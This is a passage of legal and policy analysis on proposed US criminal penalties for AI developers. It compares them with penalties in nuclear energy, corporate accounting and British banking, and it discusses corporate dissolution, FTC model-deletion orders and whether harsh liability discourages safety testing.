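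Engineers do have more time than doctors, who may have only hours to decide. A company can spend months redesigning a tool or asking a regulator for advice, if one exists. Wealth and good lawyers may help less than one would expect. Some Houston hospitals belong to HCA, the country's largest for-profit chain, and several with expert lawyers were among the most cautious. Large AI companies could likewise split into a Dallas group and a Houston group, with similar engineers working under very different legal advice.

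The response to FOSTA is better evidence of how companies would treat side projects than of how they would treat their main products. Craigslist gave up a free service to protect a profitable one, and a cloud provider might drop a small customer's AI model for the same reason. An AI company whose whole business depends on its most capable model is more like Facebook, with much to gain and the staff to manage the risk. FOSTA gives little reason to think that such a company would stop offering its model. The company may even benefit if smaller competitors leave the market.

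The possible harm from AI is also much larger, so supporters of the AI bills accept some lost work. In Texas, the doctors who waited were often delaying care that legislators wanted them to give, and the legislators gained nothing when women whose care was legal developed infections.

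## What severe penalties did in nuclear energy, accounting and banking

Texas doctors and website operators had to interpret new offences largely on their own. People who run nuclear plants, sign company accounts or manage British banks can also go to prison for serious violations, yet all three industries still find people to do the work. Supporters of the AI bills could fairly ask why AI companies would not adapt too. The answer depends on how clear each industry's law is, how heavy its penalties are, how often prosecutors use them and whether useful work declined.

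### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons are heavier than the 20-year maximum in the AI bill, though Sanders and Casar call them similar. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who breaks the ban on atomic weapons faces at least 25 years in prison, five more than the bill's maximum, and possibly life. The minimum rises to 30 years for using such a weapon or threatening to use one that the offender possesses.

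The sponsors chose the wrong nuclear offence as the comparison for most of their bill, though. Superintelligence may be comparable to a bomb, but a system with a precursor trait is more like a reactor. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can be used in a weapon, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) notes that plants making civilian fuel can also make weapons material. Despite this risk, Congress allowed people to build and run reactors with a licence, and it set a much lower maximum sentence for doing so without one than for the bomb offence.

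| Offence | Mental element | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| Building or running a reactor without a licence | Willfulness | Up to 10 years, or up to life with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
| Breaking most other nuclear rules | Willfulness | Up to 2 years, or up to 20 with the same intent |
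| Developing an AI system with a precursor trait | Recklessness is enough | Up to 20 years |

The precursor ban would double the ordinary maximum prison sentence for an unlicensed reactor and require less proof of guilt. The nuclear law sets a 20-year maximum only for people who meant to harm the country or help another one.

The ban on nuclear weapons is easy to obey because nobody builds a bomb by accident. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are rare, closely guarded and useless for most other purposes. The ban is less clear where the U.S. Code forbids people to "knowingly participate in the development of" a weapon, since a physicist might wonder how much advice counts as participation. But the government's own weapons scientists are legally exempt, and a power company has no reason to do anything that might count as developing a weapon.

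Prosecutions for developing a weapon seem to be rare. In one, Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former Los Alamos physicist, offered to help Venezuela build a bomb within 10 years, but he was dealing with an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Workers at Los Alamos Charged with Transmitting Classified Nuclear Weapons Data* (2010), Mascheroni delivered a coded 132-page document and put his fee at $793,000. The indictment included a charge of attempting to participate in developing an atomic weapon, and he faced up to life in prison.

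He eventually pleaded guilty to other offences, including passing on secret weapons data and lying to the FBI. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Scientist Sentenced to Prison* (2015). He was imprisoned for these offences, not on the drastic charge, though his case provides little evidence about deterrence.

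### Licences and capped liability

A company that wants to build a reactor can consult the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it spends much on construction. The commission's rules are long, but they separate criminal breaches from others. eCFR's *Criminal penalties*, part of the rules on reactor licences, refers to a list of sections to which criminal sanctions do not apply. Staff and directors of firms that build reactors or supply parts can go to prison for up to two years if they knowingly and willfully break a rule and seriously weaken an important component, so this offence poses little risk to an engineer who makes an honest mistake.

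In the 1950s, companies worried much more about money. They told Congress that a major accident was very unlikely but could bankrupt them, and that they would leave the field unless it limited their liability. Congress did so in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how the limit works. The owner of each plant buys $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs the public more than that, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the rest, paying up to $165.9 million per reactor. The total comes to

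$500 million + 95 × $165.9 million ≈ $16.3 billion.

Congress would have to decide who pays for any damage beyond that. In return, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release, so victims do not have to prove fault.

There is decent evidence that the liability cap mattered. In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), people living near two planned nuclear plants challenged the cap. The trial judge found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke Power could not have finished and run the plants without it, and the U.S. Supreme Court accepted this finding. The companies had an obvious interest in asking for protection, but a large firm threatened with dissolution would reason the same way. The nuclear industry still considers the cap a precondition for new reactors, so unlimited liability may be enough to keep large companies out of a lawful industry,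 even without a threat of prison.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners do not bear the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The cap for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be about $47.8 billion. The trial judge in the Duke Power case thought the cap encouraged carelessness. The Supreme Court disagreed, because companies still had to satisfy the licensing authority and would probably suffer the largest losses themselves if a reactor failed.

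Criminal penalties are a poor explanation for why American nuclear power has barely grown in two decades. The Congressional Research Service attributes the stagnation to cheap natural gas, renewable energy and weak growth in demand for electricity. Of the 13 reactors that closed between 2013 and April 2022, seven could not compete on price, three needed expensive repairs and three closed under agreements with state regulators. New reactors in Georgia ran far over budget, and the owners of two in South Carolina abandoned them. The maximum prison sentence for running a reactor without a licence has also been 10 years since 1969, through both the building boom of the 1970s and the long lull that followed, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

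Licensing is a more plausible obstacle. In 2005 Congress offered insurance against regulatory delays, and in 2024 it told the commission to work more efficiently. AI companies might face similar delays under the charter system in the Sanders and Casar bill.

### Signing a company's accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every public company to certify in writing that each financial report meets the legal requirements and "fairly presents, in all material respects," the company's condition. An executive who signs knowing that the report falls short faces up to 10 years in prison, and one who does so willfully faces up to 20.

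"Fairly" and "material" are words of degree, like "greatly" in the AI bill. But an executive can consult decades of accounting standards, a regulator that has existed since 1934 and an outside auditor. The knowledge requirement also protects her better than it would protect the researcher with the debugging tool, who knows the facts and doubts only the meaning of a word. If an executive honestly thinks her accounts are fair, she normally doesn't know they fall short, even if a court later decides they do.

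The grades of offense that carry the two maximums are hard to tell apart, because somebody who knowingly signs a false statement to investors almost always knows that this is illegal, and so signs willfully too.

Prosecutors have seldom used the offence. Plourd (2007) reported in the magazine CFO that a federal task force on corporate fraud won 1,236 convictions in its first five years, including those of 214 chief executives and presidents and 53 chief financial officers. Only three of the financial officers were convicted of violating the Sarbanes-Oxley Act directly. Prosecutors mostly relied on other charges, such as securities fraud and conspiracy.

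The best-known early trial ended in 2005, when a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, of false certification and every other charge. The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* quoted a lawyer who thought prosecutors would learn to bring fewer charges at once.

Civil enforcement is also rare. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, can punish careless certifications as well as dishonest ones under a separate part of the Act. Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg counted fewer than two dozen such cases against chief executives and chief financial officers from 2020 to 2024 (*Unflexed Muscle*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). The SEC brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in 2023 alone. In the certification cases, it usually added the claim to a fraud case, and most of the executives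 it targeted ran small companies.

A rough calculation shows how small the average risk of prison was. Suppose 10,000 companies each filed four reports a year. Their financial officers would have signed 200,000 certifications in five years, for which three officers were convicted. If an officer would pay $10 million to avoid a conviction, the average expected sanction was

(3 ÷ 200,000) × $10 million = $150 per signature.

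An honest officer's risk was lower still, and a dishonest one's was higher.

### Whether companies took fewer risks

The offence covers only false certificates. If executives responded by cancelling research or new factories, that would be overdeterrence, unless the projects were wasteful anyway.

Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter (2010), in *Sarbanes-Oxley and corporate risk-taking*, compared American public companies with British and Canadian ones, most of which did not have to follow the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. After 2002, compared with the foreign companies, American ones cut their investment in research, equipment and buildings, held more cash and had less volatile share prices.

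The comparison subtracts the change at British and Canadian companies from the change at American ones. Suppose American companies cut research from 5 to 4 percent of their assets, while British and Canadian ones cut it from 5 to 4.7 percent. The estimated effect of the Act is then a fall of 0.7 points, which is the American fall of 1 point minus the other group's 0.3. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the Act, which is doubtful here. The dot-com crash hit American technology firms especially hard, and rising oil and metal prices encouraged Canadian firms to invest more. At a conference in 2007, Lehn himself blamed both the Act and a growing number of class action lawsuits, according to ThinkAdvisor's *American Firms Shy Away From Risk-Taking* (2007).

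In *The chilling effect of Sarbanes-Oxley* (2010), a published response, the accounting scholar Aiyesha Dey called the analysis careful but urged caution about what it proved. Litvak had already tried a cleaner test in *Did the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Affect Corporate Risk-Taking?* (2007). The Act covers foreign companies whose shares trade on the main American exchanges, but not those that sell shares in the United States only through less regulated channels. Litvak matched each company with a similar one from its own country that had no American listing, which removes most of the effect of national booms and slumps. She found that risk fell at the companies the Act covered, which supports the original result.

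Ana Albuquerque and Julie Lei Zhu (2019), however, found no evidence that Section 404 of the Act had discouraged investment. This section makes companies assess their financial controls, and many executives blamed it for the Act's high cost. Smaller companies did not have to comply with it at first, so the researchers compared companies on either side of the size limit. But executives at companies of both sizes had to sign the certificates, so this comparison cannot show whether the threat of prison had an effect.

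None of these studies isolates the effect of prison sentences. The Act also gave independent directors more power and increased the liability of directors and officers. Bargeron and his co-authors found that the fall in risk-taking varied with the structure of a company's board before the Act. This suggests that the new board rules caused part of the fall, because the sentence for a false certificate is the same for every board structure. The Act probably made some companies more cautious, but an average expected sanction of $150 is unlikely to have been the main reason.

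### Britain's offence of causing a bank to fail

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the British government rescued several banks, and none of their leaders went to prison for the decisions that ruined the banks. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, complained that the bankers "got away with it", according to Kingsley Napley's *Recklessness law will not stop bankers getting away with it* (2014). By then Parliament had created an offence with a maximum sentence of seven years, but it did not take effect until March 2016, more than two years after the law passed.

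The official notes to the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* (2013) set out what a prosecutor must prove:

- The defendant was a senior manager of a bank, a building society or a large investment firm.
- She took part in a decision, or failed to prevent one, while aware that it might cause the institution to fail.
- Her conduct was "far below" what anyone could reasonably expect of a person in her position.
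- The decision caused the institution to fail.

"Far below" is vague, but the other conditions leave most people at little risk of committing the offence. A manager who approves a terrible loan does not commit it if the bank survives. The Sanders and Casar bill does not require any harm.

Those conditions also weaken the threat of prison. Suppose a banker knows that a risky strategy has a 5 percent chance of destroying her bank. If the bank fails, prosecutors have a 30 percent chance of proving that she knew of the risk, then a 40 percent chance of proving that her conduct was bad enough, and then a 50 percent chance of proving that the strategy caused the failure. Her risk of conviction is therefore 0.3 percent. If she would pay £10 million to stay out of prison, the expected sanction is equivalent to £30,000, far less than a good bonus.

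Proving what senior people knew is especially hard. A paper on the Financial Conduct Authority's website cited the head of the Serious Fraud Office as saying that the trail of incriminating emails ends in middle management. On the day the offence took effect, City AM's *Jail bankers for failure?* (2016) called it an "unworkable paper tiger".

Prosecutors do not appear to have brought any cases for the offence. This is weak evidence that it has either worked or failed, since hardly any British banks have collapsed since 2016. Silicon Valley Bank's British arm needed a rescue in 2023, when HSBC bought it for £1, but its trouble came from its American parent. There is also no good evidence that the offence has made banks lend less.

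### Duties for named managers

On the same day, Britain introduced a milder system, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Regulators approve each senior manager in advance, and the bank must write down what she is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, regulators can fine her or ban her from the industry, but they must show that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Banks themselves must certify that other staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

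Regulators have occasionally used their powers over individuals. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for not supervising a supplier properly before a computer failure that locked customers out of their accounts.

In the bank regulator's own 2020 evaluation, about 95 percent of surveyed firms said the regime had improved individual behaviour. Firms have an incentive to tell their regulator that its rules work, so the figure is probably too high. The main complaints have been about paperwork and slow approvals. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed changes meant to halve the regime's burden on firms.

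Better evidence that personal liability changes bankers' behaviour comes from nineteenth-century New England. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The laws applied only to new marriages, so bankers who married after they passed had less to lose if their bank failed. Those bankers' banks borrowed more and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The researchers found no sign that the lighter liability had increased investment in the surrounding counties. Personal liability therefore seems to have reduced dangerous risks without much reducing useful activity. But these bankers risked money rather than prison, and the law was clear.

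### What an AI offence could borrow

In all three industries, people could turn to a regulator for answers before they faced the severe penalty. The United States had a nuclear licensing authority before it had commercial reactors, and accountants and banks had long had regulators. The precursor ban would start without a regulator in place. If it took effect only after the new department had published guidance, AI developers would be in much the same position as the bankers who had two years to prepare.

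Legislators could copy any of the four offences. The table shows how each would apply to the researcher with the debugging tool and to a company that deliberately builds a dangerous system.

| Offence to copy | AI version | The researcher | The dangerous company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons | Knowingly building a system that exceeds a fixed, measurable limit | Safe if her tool is below the limit | Guilty if its system exceeds the limit |
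| Unlicensed reactors | Willfully training above a computing threshold without a licence | Safe, since her tool needs no such training run | Guilty unless it stays below the threshold |
| False certificates | Knowingly signing a false safety report | Safe if she reports honestly | Guilty only if it lies |
| Bank failure | A senior manager's gross misconduct that causes a disaster | Safe, because she is not a senior manager | Guilty only after the disaster |

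The weapons offence is the closest to a ban on capabilities, but it is also the hardest to copy in AI regulation. A language model can become good at hacking while its developer is trying to make it better at ordinary programming, whereas a utility does not enrich uranium by accident while trying to generate electricity.

The bank offence is easy to copy but would not satisfy people who fear an irreversible catastrophe, because it applies only after the harm. Offences based on licences and false reports can apply earlier, and honest developers could easily avoid them. But neither would cover a company that trained a dangerous system below the computing threshold and told the truth about it. To stop that company before any harm occurred, regulators would need the power to order it to shut the system down, and prison could then be the penalty for knowingly disobeying.

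## Whether governments dissolve large companies, and what follows

A regulator that can order a dangerous system shut down may have little need to close the company that built it. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the Sanders and Casar bill would threaten companies with closure anyway. That threat deters only if companies believe a court might carry it out. Governments have long had the legal power to dissolve companies, but they have hardly ever used it on a large one.

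### Three legal routes

An American company exists because a state granted it a charter, so the traditional way to dissolve it is for that state to revoke the charter. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the state's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery, a business court, to revoke a charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers. The court can then appoint receivers to wind up the company.

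According to Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), a law school text, courts rarely dissolve companies and reserve the penalty for severe and continual crimes. The text's example is Backpage, a site for sex ads, whose charter Delaware revoked in November 2018. Little of the business remained by then because federal agents had seized the site seven months earlier.

Federal judges can get almost the same result as dissolution with a fine. Under the guideline in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Determining the Fine* (2013), a judge should fine any organisation that "operated primarily for a criminal purpose or primarily by criminal means" enough to take all its net assets, unless the statute sets a lower maximum. The rule is still in the Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), but judges seem to apply it rarely. Federal courts sentenced 110 organisations in fiscal year 2025, all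 under other provisions, according to the Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*.

The word "primarily" could matter a great deal to AI companies. If the precursor ban made every leading model illegal, a company that sold only such a model might be operating primarily by criminal means, while a conglomerate that sold an identical model alongside many other products would not be.

France lists dissolution among the ordinary penalties for companies. Its penal code, reproduced in Sites & Cités' *La repression penale de l'habitat indigne* (2024), lets a court dissolve an organisation created to commit an offence. A court can also dissolve an organisation that was diverted from its proper purpose to commit an offence, if an individual could get at least three years in prison for it. Political parties, trade unions and public bodies are exempt.

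French courts have seldom dissolved companies. They had not dissolved any organisation under the new penal code, in force since 1994, when the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, discussed the matter in its 1999–2000 session. Baux and Timbart (2008), in *Les condamnations de personnes morales en 2005*, counted 789 convictions of companies and other organisations in 2005. A fine was the main penalty in 98 percent of them, and half the fines were €4,000 or less. The figures allow for about ten dissolutions at most. The share of fines was still 96 percent in Infostat Justice's *Le traitement judiciaire des infractions commises par les personnes morales* (2018).

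In 2009 French prosecutors asked a court to dissolve two Scientology organisations on trial for fraud, not knowing that parliament had abolished that penalty for fraud weeks earlier in a bill to simplify the law. According to *Scientologie La dissolution perdue* (2014), an account by the campaign group UNADFI, the politician behind the bill blamed the prosecutors for not checking. The court imposed fines. Parliament restored the penalty that November, as the justice ministry confirmed in its reply to Liebgott's *Question écrite n° 59264* (2009).

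### Can a federal law end a Delaware company?

Congress cannot order Delaware's attorney general to revoke a charter, because the Supreme Court does not let it force state officials to enforce federal law. It can, however, authorize federal judges to dissolve companies. The main federal racketeering law, passed in 1970, already lets judges order an enterprise dissolved if they protect the rights of innocent people. Federal judges broke up Standard Oil in 1911 under the Sherman Act, though the parent company survived and eventually became Exxon.

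A federal AI law could probably end a Delaware company in practice, even if the company stayed on Delaware's register as an empty shell. A judge could forbid the company to do business anywhere in the country and appoint receivers to sell everything it owned, as bankruptcy courts do with failed companies. Other states have less power. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Rhode Island Corporate Power Reset Act* (2026), a bill on political spending, would strip companies only of the charter privileges that Rhode Island itself had granted.

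### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accounting firms, is the usual example used to warn against treating companies severely. In October 2001, its client Enron, an energy company, was starting to collapse. One of Andersen's lawyers and several partners repeatedly reminded staff to follow the firm's policy on which documents to keep, and staff then destroyed many paper and electronic files. They stopped on November 9, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.

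Andersen and the Justice Department tried to negotiate a guilty plea. When the talks broke down, prosecutors indicted the whole firm in March 2002 on one count of obstructing justice (Brickey 2003, *Andersen's Fall from Grace*). The trial jury deliberated for seven days, reported that it was deadlocked, and convicted the firm after three more days.

Clients had begun to leave Andersen before the indictment, and by the verdict in June hundreds had gone, along with most of the American staff. The eventual sentence was only probation and a $500,000 fine, but SEC rules bar a convicted firm from auditing public companies. That bar was fatal to Andersen, which gave up public-company audits by the end of August. According to *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* (Hamdani and Klement, 2008), 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs. Many soon found similar work at the four surviving large firms,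 which also took over most of the clients.

In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed Andersen's conviction. The law punished anyone who "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuaded others to withhold documents from an official proceeding. The Court explained in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (Justia, 2005) that companies often have policies for discarding documents, and that a manager who tells staff to follow one has not necessarily done anything wrong. But the trial judge had told the jury that it could convict without finding any dishonesty, even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful.

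The government dropped the case, although the justices had not found Andersen innocent. The firm had stopped auditing public companies almost three years before the ruling. In *Significant Meaninglessness*, the Georgetown professor John Hasnas thought the ruling might prove a "very important meaningless decision", because it could affect later cases but not save Andersen. If a court dissolved a company under a disputed reading of "greatly accelerate", the company could also win its appeal too late to be saved, unless the judge had postponed the order.

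*Arthur Andersen and the capital punishment debate*, an academic article, concluded that the "death penalty" was justified in Andersen's case. The firm might have failed even without a conviction. It had already paid large settlements over other clients' accounts, and the fraud at WorldCom, another client, came to light ten days after the verdict.

### Suspended prosecutions

After the Andersen case, prosecutors used deferred prosecution agreements more often. Under these agreements, prosecutors file a criminal charge but suspend it, usually for about three years, while the company pays a penalty and reforms itself, sometimes under an outside monitor. If the company complies, they drop the charge. Under a non-prosecution agreement, they never file one. Defence lawyers encouraged the change by repeating the Andersen story, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate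 Criminal Liability*.

Three months after the Supreme Court's ruling, the accounting firm KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. It paid $456 million under a deferred prosecution agreement and survived. A conviction might have left only three large firms to audit the world's biggest companies.

In *Indicting Corporations Revisited* (2006), the lawyer Elizabeth Ainslie called the Andersen prosecution misguided and argued that civil penalties could punish the guilty part of a business with much less damage to innocent people. But leniency may also do harm. In *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, the law professors Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin found that over about a decade, prosecutions of companies had become less likely while fines had grown. Whistleblower tips, consumer complaints and banks' reports of suspicious activity all increased over the same period, though some of that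 increase may reflect more reporting rather than more crime.

### Markoff's 51 companies

For years hardly anyone checked whether convictions usually destroyed companies. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Markoff (2012; final version 2013) used a database of convicted organisations, compiled by the law professor Brandon Garrett, to trace what became of the publicly traded companies convicted from 2001 to 2010.

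An early version of the study covered 51 companies, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*. Of these, 36 were still listed on the same stock exchange and had not merged or changed their names. Another 11 had merged or found a buyer in favourable circumstances. Four had failed, but Markoff judged that none failed because of its conviction. He concluded that prosecutors should convict more companies and reserve suspended prosecutions for those whose core business a conviction would threaten.

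Andersen fits that exception. It was a private partnership, so it was not in Markoff's sample, and its conviction took away its right to audit public companies, which was its main business. By contrast, a manufacturer that pleads guilty to polluting a river can go on selling its products.

The sample also has a selection problem, because prosecutors decided which companies to convict. If they offered suspended prosecutions to the companies most likely to fail, the 51 were unusually likely to survive. Companies bargain over which legal entity pleads guilty, too. In 2009 Pfizer settled a case about illegal drug marketing by having a subsidiary plead guilty, which kept the parent eligible to sell to government health programmes. Even without selection, finding no failures among 51 companies is statistically compatible with a failure risk of up to about 6 percent. No court had ordered any of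 the 51 to dissolve, so the study covers only the side effects of a conviction.

Licensing rules determine whether an AI company would be more like Andersen or the manufacturer. Today no licence to train models requires a clean record. Under the Sanders and Casar charter system, a convicted company that lost its charter would be in Andersen's position even if its fine was small.

### What winding up an AI company would involve

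No government has dissolved a frontier AI developer, but Delaware's rules give an idea of the process. A dissolved company continues to exist for at least three years so that it can settle lawsuits, sell property and pay debts, but it cannot carry on its old business.

The staff would probably leave first. Engineers could join a competitor within weeks, as Andersen's accountants did, and take their knowledge with them. The receivers, typically lawyers or accountants, would have to persuade a few engineers to stay, since only the engineers would know where every copy of the model was and which systems depended on it. Because possessing the model would be a crime, some might refuse to handle it unless prosecutors promised them immunity.

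Customers would need time to switch to another model, and a hospital that had built its record-keeping on the banned one could take months. If the court-appointed receivers switched the model off at once, the hospital's software would stop working, but if they left it on, they would be running a system the law had banned. The court would have to choose a shutdown date, perhaps a later one for essential services.

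Creditors might lose a great deal because the company could not legally sell its most valuable asset, but they could be repaid in full if its cloud providers found other customers. Suppose a company once worth $100 billion raises $30 billion by selling its chips, buildings and other lawful property. It owes lenders and staff $10 billion and has promised cloud providers $60 billion for future computing. If the providers find other customers and lose only 30 percent of that $60 billion, their claim is $18 billion. The company then owes $28 billion, which leaves $2 billion for shareholders.

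But a law that bans the most capable models also reduces demand for computing. If the providers lose 60 percent, they claim $36 billion and total debts reach $46 billion. Shareholders then get nothing, and creditors of equal rank get about 65 cents on the dollar. Delaware law also lets the court set money aside for claims likely to arise within five years, or up to ten, such as lawsuits by people the model harmed. That would delay the final payments.

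The model weights would be the hardest part of dissolving an AI company. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Cloud providers and outside testers may hold copies as well as the company, and nobody can recall weights the company has published. If a court dissolved the company before the bill's new department opened, someone else would have to guard or destroy the weights, and the security staff who had protected them might be leaving at the same time.

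The court would also have to decide when to destroy the model weights. They would be evidence in the criminal case, and the company would want them back if it won on appeal. If they were destroyed immediately, overturning a wrongful conviction could not restore them. Keeping them through years of appeals would risk theft by criminals or foreign governments. A judge could reduce both problems, though not eliminate them, by ordering the receivers to keep one encrypted copy offline and delete the rest.

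### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used a narrower penalty than dissolution, requiring companies to delete models or algorithms they built with data they should not have had.

| Company | Year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | It deceptively collected Facebook users' data | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
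| Everalbum | 2021 | It misled users of its photo app about facial recognition | Models trained on their photos |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo | 2022 | They collected children's data without parental consent | The data and algorithms derived from it |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Its facial recognition wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | The images and models built from them |

Everalbum, which renamed itself Paravision, stayed in the facial recognition business with a newer model that it said did not use the photos. The penalty removed only the product of the violation. Cambridge Analytica had already gone bankrupt before it received its order.

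These orders are an imperfect precedent. They dealt with improperly obtained data, whereas the AI bills address what a model can do, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law. Companies settled most of the cases, so courts have had little chance to decide how far the power extends. The commission has also become more reluctant to restrict AI companies. In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a maker of writing software, after the Trump administration told it to review orders that burdened AI innovation. That order had banned a product but had not required Rytr to delete a model.

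Deleting a model would not erase what engineers had learned. The company could train a similar system again, probably faster, or keep a smaller model that it had trained on the banned one's outputs. A deletion order would therefore have to cover these models too and require inspections. Even so, it would spare most of the staff and creditors, and customers could often switch to an older model from the same company.

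### Does a penalty too drastic to use deter anyone?

One view is that companies ignore a threat nobody expects the state to carry out. The opposite view is that even a tiny chance of dissolution is enough, because the company would lose everything. Let p be the chance of conviction, q the chance that a judge then dissolves the company, and V its value. The expected sanction is

p × q × V.

If a $100 billion company has a 5 percent chance of conviction (p), and a judge would dissolve it in 1 percent of convictions (q), its expected loss is $50 million. Suppose the judge could instead order the company to delete a model worth $5 billion in future profit, and would do so in 90 percent of convictions. The expected loss would then be 5 percent of 90 percent of $5 billion, or $225 million. Deletion is the milder penalty, but the company expects to lose more from it because judges would use it far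 more often.

A small chance of dissolution can still stop small projects. For example, the large firm drops its lawful $50 million project, described earlier, once q exceeds 10 percent. But if a forbidden project would earn the firm $2 billion and carries a 5 percent chance of conviction, the firm drops it only once q exceeds 40 percent.

The chance of dissolution probably also falls as a company grows, since closing a large one hurts more bystanders. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, Boeing agreed in 2024 to plead guilty to fraud, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the Justice Department dropped the charge in return for payments and promises of reform. Boeing is a major military supplier and one of two companies that make most of the world's large airliners. Governments that depend on a few AI developers would have similar reasons not to dissolve them.

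Hamdani and Klement also pointed out that the threat of dissolution can give a large company little reason to monitor its staff, because it cannot prevent every violation and a court can dissolve it only once. A $100 billion company that expected 20 violations a year, each with a 40 percent chance of leading to conviction and dissolution, would almost certainly not survive. If better monitoring cut the number to 15, the company's chance of survival would rise by only about 0.04 percentage points, worth $43 million. If each conviction brought a $1 billion fine instead, the same monitoring would save an expected $2 billion. The example is extreme, but it fits a vague law under which many everyday projects might be violations.

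Supporters of dissolution can reasonably reply that prosecutors can use the threat in negotiations. Hamdani and Klement considered companies' willingness to help prosecute their own employees the most telling evidence that companies fear a conviction. The law professor Mary Kreiner Ramirez argued for a corporate death penalty in *The Science Fiction of Corporate Criminal Liability*, three years after Andersen closed. A regulator with that power could probably get an AI company to delete a model or accept inspectors without a trial, but an innocent company would face the same pressure to settle.

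Preparation would make the threat of dissolution more credible. In September 2008 American regulators seized Washington Mutual, a bank with $307 billion in assets, and sold its banking business to JPMorgan Chase the same day. Its branches opened as usual the next morning. The regulators were handling a bank failure, not punishing a crime, but they could close the bank because they had a buyer ready and an agency that did such work regularly. An AI regulator could require similar plans in advance, including a list of every copy of the model's weights and a backup supplier for essential customers. But no competitor could lawfully take over a banned model the way JPMorgan took over the bank's business, so some customers would lose part of their service however well the regulator prepared.

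## Whether severe penalties discourage safety testing and accident reports

An AI regulator can act against a dangerous model only after someone discovers the danger. The developer usually has the first chance to find it, because it can test the model before anyone else has access. But if guilt depends on what the developer knew, a test that reveals a banned capability also creates evidence against the people who ran it.

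If the researcher with the debugging tool never measures how much it speeds up research, a prosecutor may struggle to prove that she knew about the effect. If she measures it and finds a 30 percent speedup, the prosecutor could use her record of the result as evidence that she knew.

### Reasons not to look

In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) examined defamation, wrongful death and speech that helps someone commit a crime. Where the law requires at least recklessness, they wrote, developers might protect themselves by "not inquiring into what their model says or why". Repairs carry a similar risk. Retraining a chatbot to stop it giving dangerous advice makes it safer, but can also show that the company knew about the advice.

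In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued that developers have a "perverse incentive" to suppress records of danger unless the law requires them to keep them. They quoted published legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later implicate the company. They also cited Grimshaw v. Ford (1981), in which Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness of the Pinto's fuel tank. But Ford lost because it sold the car after seeing the results, so the case also gives companies a reason to fix the faults that tests reveal.

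AI developers produce a lot of evidence that could be used against them. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that safety software generates internal risk scores and logs, which the other side in a lawsuit could demand. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports evidence from cyber insurance that companies bury investigation findings to avoid creating proof of negligence, and turn to lawyers when safety engineers would be more useful. Those companies mostly feared lawsuits, so the problem can arise without any threat of prison. Nobody seems to have measured how many AI safety tests companies skip for this reason.

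### Punishing people who avoid finding out

Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge under the doctrine of wilful blindness. In Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011), the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) gives the example of a drug company that could confirm a suspected side effect with one cheap check and chooses not to. Henderson and his co-authors thought that wider use of the doctrine would reduce the incentive to stay ignorant, but that courts might not extend it that far.

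Wilful blindness requires a belief that something is highly probable, so it doesn't cover a developer who sees a 10 percent chance that its model has a banned trait. A recklessness offence could cover that developer, since 10 percent may well be a substantial risk. But recklessness normally requires awareness of the risk, so a manager could still gain by making sure nobody estimates it. ControlAI's draft bill would close this gap, because its definition of recklessness does not require awareness.

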